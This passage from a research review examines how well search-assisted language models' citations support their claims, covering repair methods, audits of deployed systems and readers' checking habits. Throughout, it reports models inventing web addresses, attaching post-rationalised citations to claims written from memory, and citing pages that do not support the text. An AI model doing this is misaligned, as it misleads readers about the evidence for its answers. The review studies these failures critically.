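Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair claims that a detector had flagged in 916 RAGTruth answers. The first deleted the claim, the second replaced it with the most similar text in the source, and the third had a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system used a simpler repair or deleted the claim. The table gives the verdicts of one LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B.

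| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 70.5% |

In one answer, a claim included a woman's arrest date and her possible prison term of 15 years, but only the prison term was in the source. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while rewriting it removed only the date. A good rewrite of S5 would likewise keep the comparison with the industry and remove the export contracts. Replacement sometimes went badly wrong, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a complaint about its menu.

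Three judges ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed widely about how many answers still contained unsupported content. One found it in 97.7% of the answers even after rewriting. All three flagged most of the answers that the annotators considered clean, so the percentages in the table are probably too high. The ranking partly results from the measure, because a system can always lower its error rate by making fewer claims. Nobody tested which version readers would find most useful.

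Because of false alarms, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of those answers.

A system can also choose between complete answers instead of editing one. Niu and colleagues took two answers to each question from different models and kept one in which their detector flagged no faults. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this cut the share of faulty answers from 9.8% to 4.8%. For two weaker models, the share fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but neither answer passed for 122 of the 450 questions.

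### Abstaining, falling back and warning

In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) have a system return an answer to each question and a prediction of whether the passages support that answer. They score the two together. Precision is the share of accepted answers that the passages support. Recall is the share of answerable questions for which the system both writes a supported answer and accepts it.

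Checking support after writing the answer worked better than asking beforehand whether the passages were good enough. For models with about 70 billion parameters, telling the model to reply that it did not know when the passages lacked the answer worked nearly as well. With Qwen2.5-72B, this instruction had an average F1 of 71.8, compared with 72.5 for the best method. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 29.3 for the instruction and 59.0 for the best method. The instruction also gives the developer no threshold to adjust, and a medical product might need one.

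Filice and colleagues tested three responses to a rejected answer:

- **Answer from memory.** The model tries again without the passages. On biomedical questions, half of which the passages could not answer, this raised accuracy by 10.4% for Llama-3-70B and 8.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. It barely helped two small Falcon models, and it did little for most models on two datasets where the passages usually contained the answer.
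- **Ask a larger model.** A cheap model answers most questions, and an expensive one takes over the rejected ones. A better support check gave higher accuracy for the same number of handovers.
- **Abstain.** The system declines to answer. Here it worked best to combine the support check with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct, so that the system could still give an unsupported answer if the model was confident in it.

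Answering from memory can improve accuracy, but it leaves the answer unsupported. Any citation the system then added would be post-rationalised, like the one in S4.

These experiments used short factual questions, where the passages either support the whole answer or do not. Rejecting a longer answer because of one unsupported claim is wasteful, since it also discards the supported ones. Rejecting the five-sentence answer about Harrow Pumps, for example, would remove four supported sentences along with the unsupported one about export contracts.

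A system can keep doubtful text and mark it with a warning. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) includes one checking prompt that removes unsupported claims and another that keeps them with a label such as "uncertain". With labels, the 1,549 wrongly flagged claims in the study by Mulakkayala and colleagues would have stayed in the answers, though with some unnecessary doubt. Bouke similarly recommends using the context test to point a human reviewer to suspicious sentences and to show a likely supporting passage for the rest. Three annotators checked the passages the test suggested for 120 supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and about another 24% supported part of it.

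## How often the citations of deployed systems fail

A citation in a commercial product can fail because the link is broken, the page is about something else, the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim, or the page supports the claim but is unreliable. Researchers have measured all of these failures, but the audits below don't test provenance or cover any model released since autumn 2026.

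### Links that never worked

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses from answers written in 2025 by two deep research agents and eight ordinary models with a search tool. They used software to request each page and, if it did not load, to look for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted an address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it did not.

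| System | Addresses | Dead | Apparently invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These five include the models with the lowest and highest rates of invented addresses among the ten, 3.0% and 13.3%. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent more addresses than search-assisted models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But this difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight search-assisted models.

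None of the dead links from the four search-assisted OpenAI models were stale, so all of them were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues think these models may write some addresses without copying them from search results. The samples were small, at 296 to 402 addresses per model.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine has never saved many real pages, and their method counts these as invented if they disappear, which makes the rate too high. They also left out pages that refused automated visitors, but this hid very few dead links, since 99.7% of a sample they opened in a real browser were on working sites.

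They also collected 168,021 addresses from three newer models answering experts' questions. Dead links made up 9.4% of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. The software took these addresses from the providers' search records, so they may include pages that a search returned but the answer never cited.

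SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical references that Rao and colleagues summarise, found that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time, while models with retrieval invented none.

Dead links are also fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, though most of those probably worked. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

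The tool shows only that a page exists. Gemini used it after writing its answer, so a page it first found then might support a claim but could not have been the source of that claim.

### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked links, relevance and support in the same reports. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions in their own agent, so the results apply to the models and not to finished products such as ChatGPT. The paper, from May 2026, gives no test dates. Software loaded each cited page, an LLM judge checked whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and a second LLM check tested whether the page supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Anything uncertain counted as a failure. The table shows seven of the models.

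| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had working links for at least 94% of their citations and relevant pages for at least 80%, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

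The method probably makes support look worse than it is. The software applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If the first four sentences of the Harrow answer had only one citation, to the trade association's page, after S4, the software would also pair that page with the two revenue sentences, and both would fail. Some readers would interpret the citation the same way, but others would take it to cover only the founding year. The software also judges each citation separately, so S2 would fail twice even with its proper citations, because they support it only together.

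The verdicts also depend on how much of each page the judge read. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters, which is usually enough to recognise a topic, but the paper doesn't specify a limit for the support judge. If the same limit applied, the support judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. The same kind of fault led Cochran to withdraw a finding. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 support verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but they don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people.

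### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
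| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was about 42 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 42%. Working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many pages.

The scoring could also explain part of the fall. An agent that runs more searches probably writes a longer report, with more sentences that combine information from several pages or share a citation with neighbouring sentences. The software would fail many of those sentences even if the model had handled its sources well.

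The samples may also have been small, but the paper does not report how many citations each row contains. At two calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. In the main test, where the leading models made 73–211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, about ten points more than in this test with a limit of 100 calls. Both models' scores declined over the whole range, so some of the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

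### Testing finished products

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, tested products through their public websites, with results as of 27 August 2025. They used 303 questions, of which 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Software scored each answer on eight measures:

- whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side
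- whether it does so with full confidence
- the share of statements that are relevant to the question
- the share of listed sources that the answer never cites
- the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports
- the share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements
- citation accuracy
- citation thoroughness

The last two have the same numerator:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

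citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80%, but the figures in the paper's tables range from 31.4% for GPT-5 with web search to 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemini's deep research mode, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

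Other figures in the tables are also suspicious. For three of the seven systems in the deep research table, the shares of relevant statements and unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, though their definitions don't require this. Perplexity's deep research mode has a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet reportedly 97.5% of its relevant statements have no support from any listed source. Both could be true if nearly all its good citations were on irrelevant statements, but a mistake seems at least as likely. GPT-5 judged the support, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with people's on 100 checks. The audit is reasonable evidence that many citations in these products were wrong in August 2025, but weak evidence about any single product.

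A claim with a wrong citation may still have a source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that products often cited an irrelevant page when another page in their list supported the statement. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorts claims by whether their support is in the attached citation, another cited page, a search result that the answer did not cite, or none of these. Cited pages supported most of the supported claims, but for a substantial fraction, the supporting page was cited in a different part of the answer.

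ChatGPT's claims had an average factuality score of 3.47 when their own citation supported them, 3.35 when another cited page did, and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims with no support averaged 2.84. A misplaced citation therefore mainly wastes the reader's time, but finding no support at all is also a sign that the claim may be false. The unsupported claims may have come from the models' memory.

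### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected them for 3,611 health questions on 16–18 September 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The paper does not state which version of Gemini wrote the overviews.

A classifier called HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it. Each statement was a whole paragraph or bullet point, and it passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed. Agnoli and colleagues used four verdicts and excluded headings and conversational text.

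| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 24,060 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A cited page backs the statement | 23.8% |
| Unsupported | The software could read every cited page, and none backs the statement | 26.8% |
| Indeterminate | No readable page backs the statement, but at least one cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |
| Uncited | A factual statement with no citation | 20.8% |
| (Set aside) | Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |

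The main result, that cited pages supported 47.1% of statements, covers only the first two rows, or about half of all the text. The treatment of unreadable pages also affects the rate. A statement with one supporting page and one unreadable page counts as supported, but if the readable page does not support it, the statement is excluded as indeterminate. Counting every indeterminate statement as unsupported would lower the rate to 39%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56%.

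HallOumi agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people saw support that HallOumi had missed. It recognised 51 of the 67 statements that people called supported (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 that they called unsupported (90.9%). Agnoli and colleagues used these two rates to correct the result:

corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45–69%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Each person also judged a different set of statements, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

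In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, and the share was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk. When GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, those without citations scored about as well as the others. An overview's support rate was also unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write from memory and then look for pages that agree, which would make the citations post-rationalised. They acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data. Classifier errors would also hide a weak relationship between support and accuracy.

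An earlier audit of the same product found far fewer failures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, searched for 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of 98,020 claims from these overviews. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For health queries, about 5% of claims lacked proper support.

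Even the 11.0% may be too high. The software did not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as errors when a page had changed before the software read it. But the rate could instead be too low. The people who checked the judge's verdicts saw only the sources that the judge had matched to each claim, so their 98% agreement with the judge may overstate its accuracy.

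The two audits used different questions and ran at different times, and Google may have changed the product between them. Xu and colleagues used short, popular queries, while many of Agnoli and colleagues' health questions were long and came from simulated conversations. To score each claim, Xu and colleagues let Grok 4.1 Fast search all the pages an overview cited, and they accepted vaguely worded support. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for the particular statement being checked. They also mention an evaluation of AI Overviews by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, which used the same classifier and found 67% of statements supported. That is about midway between their 47.1% and the 89% that Xu and colleagues found, so the choice of judge may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

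### How reliable the cited pages are

A citation can be correct and faithful and still mislead the reader if the cited page is propaganda. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on topics including health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They ran the tests through the assistants' websites in the second half of 2025 and rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets.

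| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site | Claims supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |

The first two percentages leave out sites without a rating. Only about 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited an average of 20 sources per chat, so 15% of its chats included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

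GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose slightly, from 1.8% to 2.7%, when prompts were worded as if the user believed the false claim. GPT-5 used better sources in the 10% of chats where it switched to a longer reasoning mode, but the switch was automatic, so the questions in those chats may have been different.

The test also favoured the assistants in some respects, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their sites made up 16–35% of the citations. Topics with less coverage may leave an assistant with worse sources. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sites, published an audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified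 such a site as partisan.

Whether Google's AI Overviews cite better sources than its ordinary results depends on which results are compared. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited health pages scored slightly worse than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six criteria, such as whether a qualified author or reviewer was identifiable. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, at 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms. The top three results alone were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of cited sources was largely independent of how well they supported the overviews' claims.

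### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Two of these audits tested GPT-5 with web search through the public website in the second half of 2025. Vykopal and colleagues found support for 84.5% of its claims, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured its citation accuracy at 31.4%. Some of the difference comes from the questions, because debunked rumours have many pages written about them. But the scoring rules alone can produce a gap of that size, as the Harrow answer shows. The table assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

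| Scoring rule | Harrow's score |
|---|---|
| Each citation alone (Onweller and colleagues) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Each bullet against its own citations, with every sentence a bullet (Agnoli and colleagues) | 3/5 (60%) |
| Each claim against all the cited sources together (Xu and colleagues) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Each paragraph against its own citations, with the answer as one paragraph (Agnoli and colleagues) | 1/1 (100%) |

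In the last row, S2 and S5 still fail, but the paragraph passes because three of its five sentences pass. Google could therefore change that audit's result just by changing how it formats an overview.

Uncited sentences cause a similar problem. Vykopal and colleagues checked them against every source in the chat, which makes support easier to find. Agnoli and colleagues left them out of the support rate and reported them separately. Onweller and colleagues assigned them the next citation in the passage. Under either of the last two rules, removing the citation from S5 would raise the Harrow system's score from 3/6 to 3/5 when counting citations and from 3/5 to 3/4 when counting bullets. The answer would still contain the invented export contracts, and the reader would have one fewer source.

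Comparisons between models in the same audit are safer because the questions and the judge are the same, but scores can still depend on citation style. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, a model that puts one citation at the end of each paragraph would score lower than one that cites every sentence, even if both took the same facts from the same pages.

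## Why readers miss the unsupported parts of an answer

None of Harrow's three sources mentions export contracts, but most readers of S5 would probably never find out. Experiments show that citations make people trust an answer slightly more, and click records show that people seldom open them. The other explanations rest mainly on reasoning, because researchers have rarely tested whether readers notice one unsupported claim among several supported ones.

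### Citations make an answer look more credible

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online on 13 March 2024 and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The website cut each answer to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers that revealed a web address when participants hovered over them. Some participants got the top results of a Google search for the answer. The researchers call these citations valid, although they don't report checking that the pages supported the answers. Others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

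Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations earned no more trust than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but still more than answers with none. A random citation looked like a valid one until someone hovered over it, which participants did for only about a tenth of the cited answers. The difference in trust between random and valid citations therefore probably comes from the participants who hovered, or from chance differences between the groups.

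When participants looked at a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so a random citation may lose its benefit once someone looks at it. But this comparison uses only some of the 193 answers that participants checked, and participants chose which answers to check. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources, so the overall link that Ding and colleagues found between checking and low trust does not show that checking lowers trust.

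Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment between 20 March and 2 April 2024. Their 4,927 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. All of them saw Google's AI search answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Trust was 0.09 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the group shown the answers with their links than in the group shown them without. The effect was small, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries.

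One of those three was about government policies to fight inflation. Google's answer included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and one of its links led to an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Showing the links still raised trust in this answer.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants trusted these answers 0.02 points less than answers whose links were all good, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude in their abstract that links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". However, the other links in each altered answer were still good, so the experiment does not show how people react when every link is bad.

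Users' votes suggest a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people compare two anonymous answers from search-assisted models and choose the better one, collecting more than 12,000 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025. For about 800 of the conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). These are only correlations, and voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind.

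In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot and found that the presence of citations was usually enough to convince them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link to a site connected with the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to offer training in talking to people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts.

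The effect on trust may not last once people learn how good an answer is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer, with or without signs of its sources or the chatbot's confidence. The signs slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared when they learned whether the answer was right. Readers of S5 don't get that feedback unless they check the claim themselves.

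### Few readers open the sources

Three other teams have recorded what people do with citations. In a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates questions to ask nine chat assistants. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people write short essays using a chatbot that showed its sources in one of four ways or not at all.

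| Study | Date of the data | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | March 2024 | Cited answers where the participant hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Assistants as of July 2025 | Rates of hovering over and clicking on references | Below 25% for every assistant |
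| He and Liu | Published December 2025 | Average clicks on sources per person in a whole session | 0.32–0.85, depending on the display |

The undergraduates had to judge whether each answer was accurate, but nobody told them to use the references. They used references most with ChatGPT, and even there the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study had only 12 participants, so it gives a rough idea of behaviour but cannot reliably rank the assistants.

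The 1% figure comes from ordinary browsing, so it is the best guide to everyday use, but it probably misses some checks. Chapekis and colleagues counted only clicks on the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, after the visits, so some people may have seen different links. Others may have checked an answer through the ordinary search results, which people clicked on in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Habits may also have changed since March 2025, when the visits took place.

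Readers can notice a problem without clicking on a source, so a low click rate does not show that they missed it. A reader who knows the pump industry, for example, might already doubt the export contracts. Some displays also show enough of a source to make a click unnecessary. In the experiment by He and Liu, people clicked least when hovering over a citation opened a preview of the source. When previews were always visible below or beside the answer, people hovered over sources about 24–27 times each, compared with 4–5 times in the other two displays. Some of that hovering may have been the mouse crossing a crowded screen.

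Hovering over a citation can also make readers look more careful than they are. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, hovering showed only a web address, which is rarely enough to confirm a claim. Even readers who open the page might find the industry's growth rate there and never look for the contracts.

Li and Aral looked for signs that people had noticed the bad links. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, so a bad link there should have been the easiest to spot. Those who got one did not trust the answer significantly less. But the margin of error was about twice as large as the whole benefit of showing links, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of trust.

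People say they are more careful than the click rates suggest. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US users of AI chatbots by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 1.4% said always, and 3.9% said never. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. The survey and the click rates can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in fifty verifies answers some of the time.

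Readers may also skip checking an answer or check it in a way that adds little. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants with high trust in chatbots accepted the answers without consulting other sources, although they could have. Others verified an answer by asking the same chatbot again. If a reader asked the Harrow system again and it repeated its claim about export contracts, the reader might feel more certain without having any new evidence.

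### Checking costs more than it seems to return

A supported claim is usually quicker to check than an unsupported one. A reader can confirm S1 by finding one sentence in the annual report. To establish that the export contracts in S5 have no source, the reader has to read all of the trade association's page, then search the report and its table in case the system cited the wrong source.

Citation links do little to help readers notice unsupported claims. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2025) points out that reading cited sources takes considerable effort and that a link reveals little about the evidence behind it. According to *Verified Misguidance* (2026), users cannot judge citations without examining each source, which is the work an AI answer is supposed to save them. In one example, ten models gave the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Some cited the US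 National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs, but readers could not have known this from the conclusion alone.

A single check will also usually find nothing wrong. One Claude model in that study gave an average of 12.7 citations per response, and 13.1% of its citations failed a test of fidelity to the source. About 63% of its responses contained at least one such failure, but a reader who opened one citation at random would have had about a 13% chance of finding one. After several checks that found no failures, a reader could reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time.

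Most of the evidence that the effort of checking matters comes from other kinds of AI advice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of company chatbots, argues that sources make verification easier, but warns that studies of real use are rare.

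Users give mixed accounts of whether checking takes too much time. One of the students who used Copilot did not open the cited website and told Seymour and colleagues, "I don't want to spend more time on it." But when Warren and colleagues asked people whether fact-checking AI answers takes too much time, the average response was 2.92 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral. People may not think of checking as a burden if they seldom consider doing it.

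### A citation mark does not show how much text it covers

The citation in S5 follows both the comparison with the industry and the claim about export contracts. A reader who opens the cited page finds that the industry grew 6%, which matches part of the sentence, and may conclude that the page supports all of it.

*CiteEval* (2025) discusses the same problem in a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited source supports only the part about the hub, and the part about the switch comes from the model's memory. The paper argues that the citation may mislead readers into trusting the whole sentence, but that removing it would make the supported part look unsupported too. It bases this argument on examples and does not test it on readers.

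Researchers who label citations also have to decide what a missing citation means. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has separate categories for uncited sentences whose source appears elsewhere in the same section, those whose source appears in an earlier section, and those that need no citation. It distinguishes all three from claims whose source is unknown, but they all look the same to a reader because none has a citation.

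Human writers leave readers with this problem too. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined only sentences that had their own citations, because the source for an uncited sentence may be cited in a different one. Readers used to such writing have learned to assume that a citation covers more than the sentence it is attached to. This can be reasonable for an encyclopedia article, whose editor may have read the source and know which sentences it supports. But a language model may have added the export contracts without any source, and readers who make the same assumption will think a nearby citation supports them.

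In their audits of deployed systems, Onweller and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues also used scoring rules that differ on how much text a citation covers. Readers probably disagree about this too. An experiment could test this by asking people to underline the words they think each citation covers.

### Supported sentences may lend credibility to their neighbours

The first three sentences of the Harrow answer are correct and well sourced. A reader who checks them, or just recognises the figures, may be less suspicious by the time they reach S5. Researchers could test this by showing the claim about export contracts to one group after several supported sentences and to another group after several unsupported ones. If the first group believed the claim more, the preceding sentences would be the likely reason.

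There seem to be few, if any, experiments of this kind. Several come close but vary something else. In Li and Aral's experiment, bad links appeared next to good ones and did not noticeably reduce trust. This fits the idea that good citations make readers less suspicious of bad ones, but we would also expect it if people hardly looked at the links. Both versions also used the same answer text, so the experiment did not vary whether a claim had support.

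*eTracer* (2026) had 30 people judge 35 sentences from generated answers. The source contained only supporting evidence for 15 of the sentences and evidence against the other 20. The study compared three ways of displaying the evidence but did not vary which sentences appeared together, so it cannot show whether one sentence affected how people judged the next.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged statements about data, some of them false. They rated false statements as less accurate when they had citations that opened a window with the steps and results of the analysis than when they had computer code or no explanation. Citations can therefore lower trust in a false claim if they show the reader the conflicting evidence, which an ordinary link does not do.

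*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes the implied truth effect, in which people who see warnings on some content think unmarked content is more accurate than it is. Similarly, a detector that flagged one bad sentence in an answer could make the bad sentences it missed look better. With citations, the worry is that citing sources for some sentences improves the reader's opinion of the rest.

Some of this effect would be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be careful, with 2% of its claims unsupported, or careless, with 30% unsupported. Before any checks, the chance that a given claim is unsupported is 16%. If three claims check out, the probability that the system is careful rises from 50% to 73%:

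0.98³ / (0.98³ + 0.70³) ≈ 0.73

The chance that the next claim is unsupported then falls to about 9%. The reader has good reason to be less suspicious, provided the next claim is the same kind as the ones already checked.

The Harrow answer doesn't meet that condition. Its first three sentences give figures, which the system copied or calculated, while the end of S5 gives a cause. A system can report revenue reliably and still invent reasons for it, so checking the figures reveals little about whether the claim about the contracts is true.

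Readers may miss more unsupported claims when an answer is complex. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people who checked data that an AI had extracted from documents, and found preliminary evidence that they relied on the AI's answers inappropriately more often when those answers were complex. A long answer with many citations might have the same effect, but the study did not test the effect of neighbouring sentences.

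### A post-rationalised citation passes the reader's check

S4 is a problem even for a careful reader. The model wrote Harrow's founding year from memory, but the cited page also gives the year, so opening the page cannot reveal that the model didn't get it there. These studies don't measure how often such a citation leads readers to a wrong conclusion.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues happened to create this situation. The chatbot wrote its answer before the website searched for pages to cite, so none of those pages, even the ones that supported the answer, could have influenced it. Participants saw only an answer with a citation and could not tell which came first.

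Most readers would have no reason to suspect that parts of an answer are unsupported. The students in the study by Seymour and colleagues usually thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. The researchers note that this is fairly close to how Copilot works, but it leaves out what the model learned in training. Someone who thinks of Copilot this way would assume that a claim with a matching citation came from the cited page.

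Checking S4 could then make the reader more willing to believe S5, which cites the same page. A reader who finds the founding year there may assume that the system used the page carefully and that the export contracts are there too, even though S4 is no evidence of how carefully the system used the page. This is an inference about what readers would think, and a good test would compare their trust in S5 with and without a check of S4.

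Checking an answer with a search engine may lead the reader back to the same source. Many of the students said they would check this way, and they believed Copilot also got its information from a search engine. If a search for Harrow's founding year returned the same trade association page, it would not independently confirm the year. A search could still help with S5, because finding no report of export contracts would give the reader a reason to doubt them.

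### When skipping the check is reasonable

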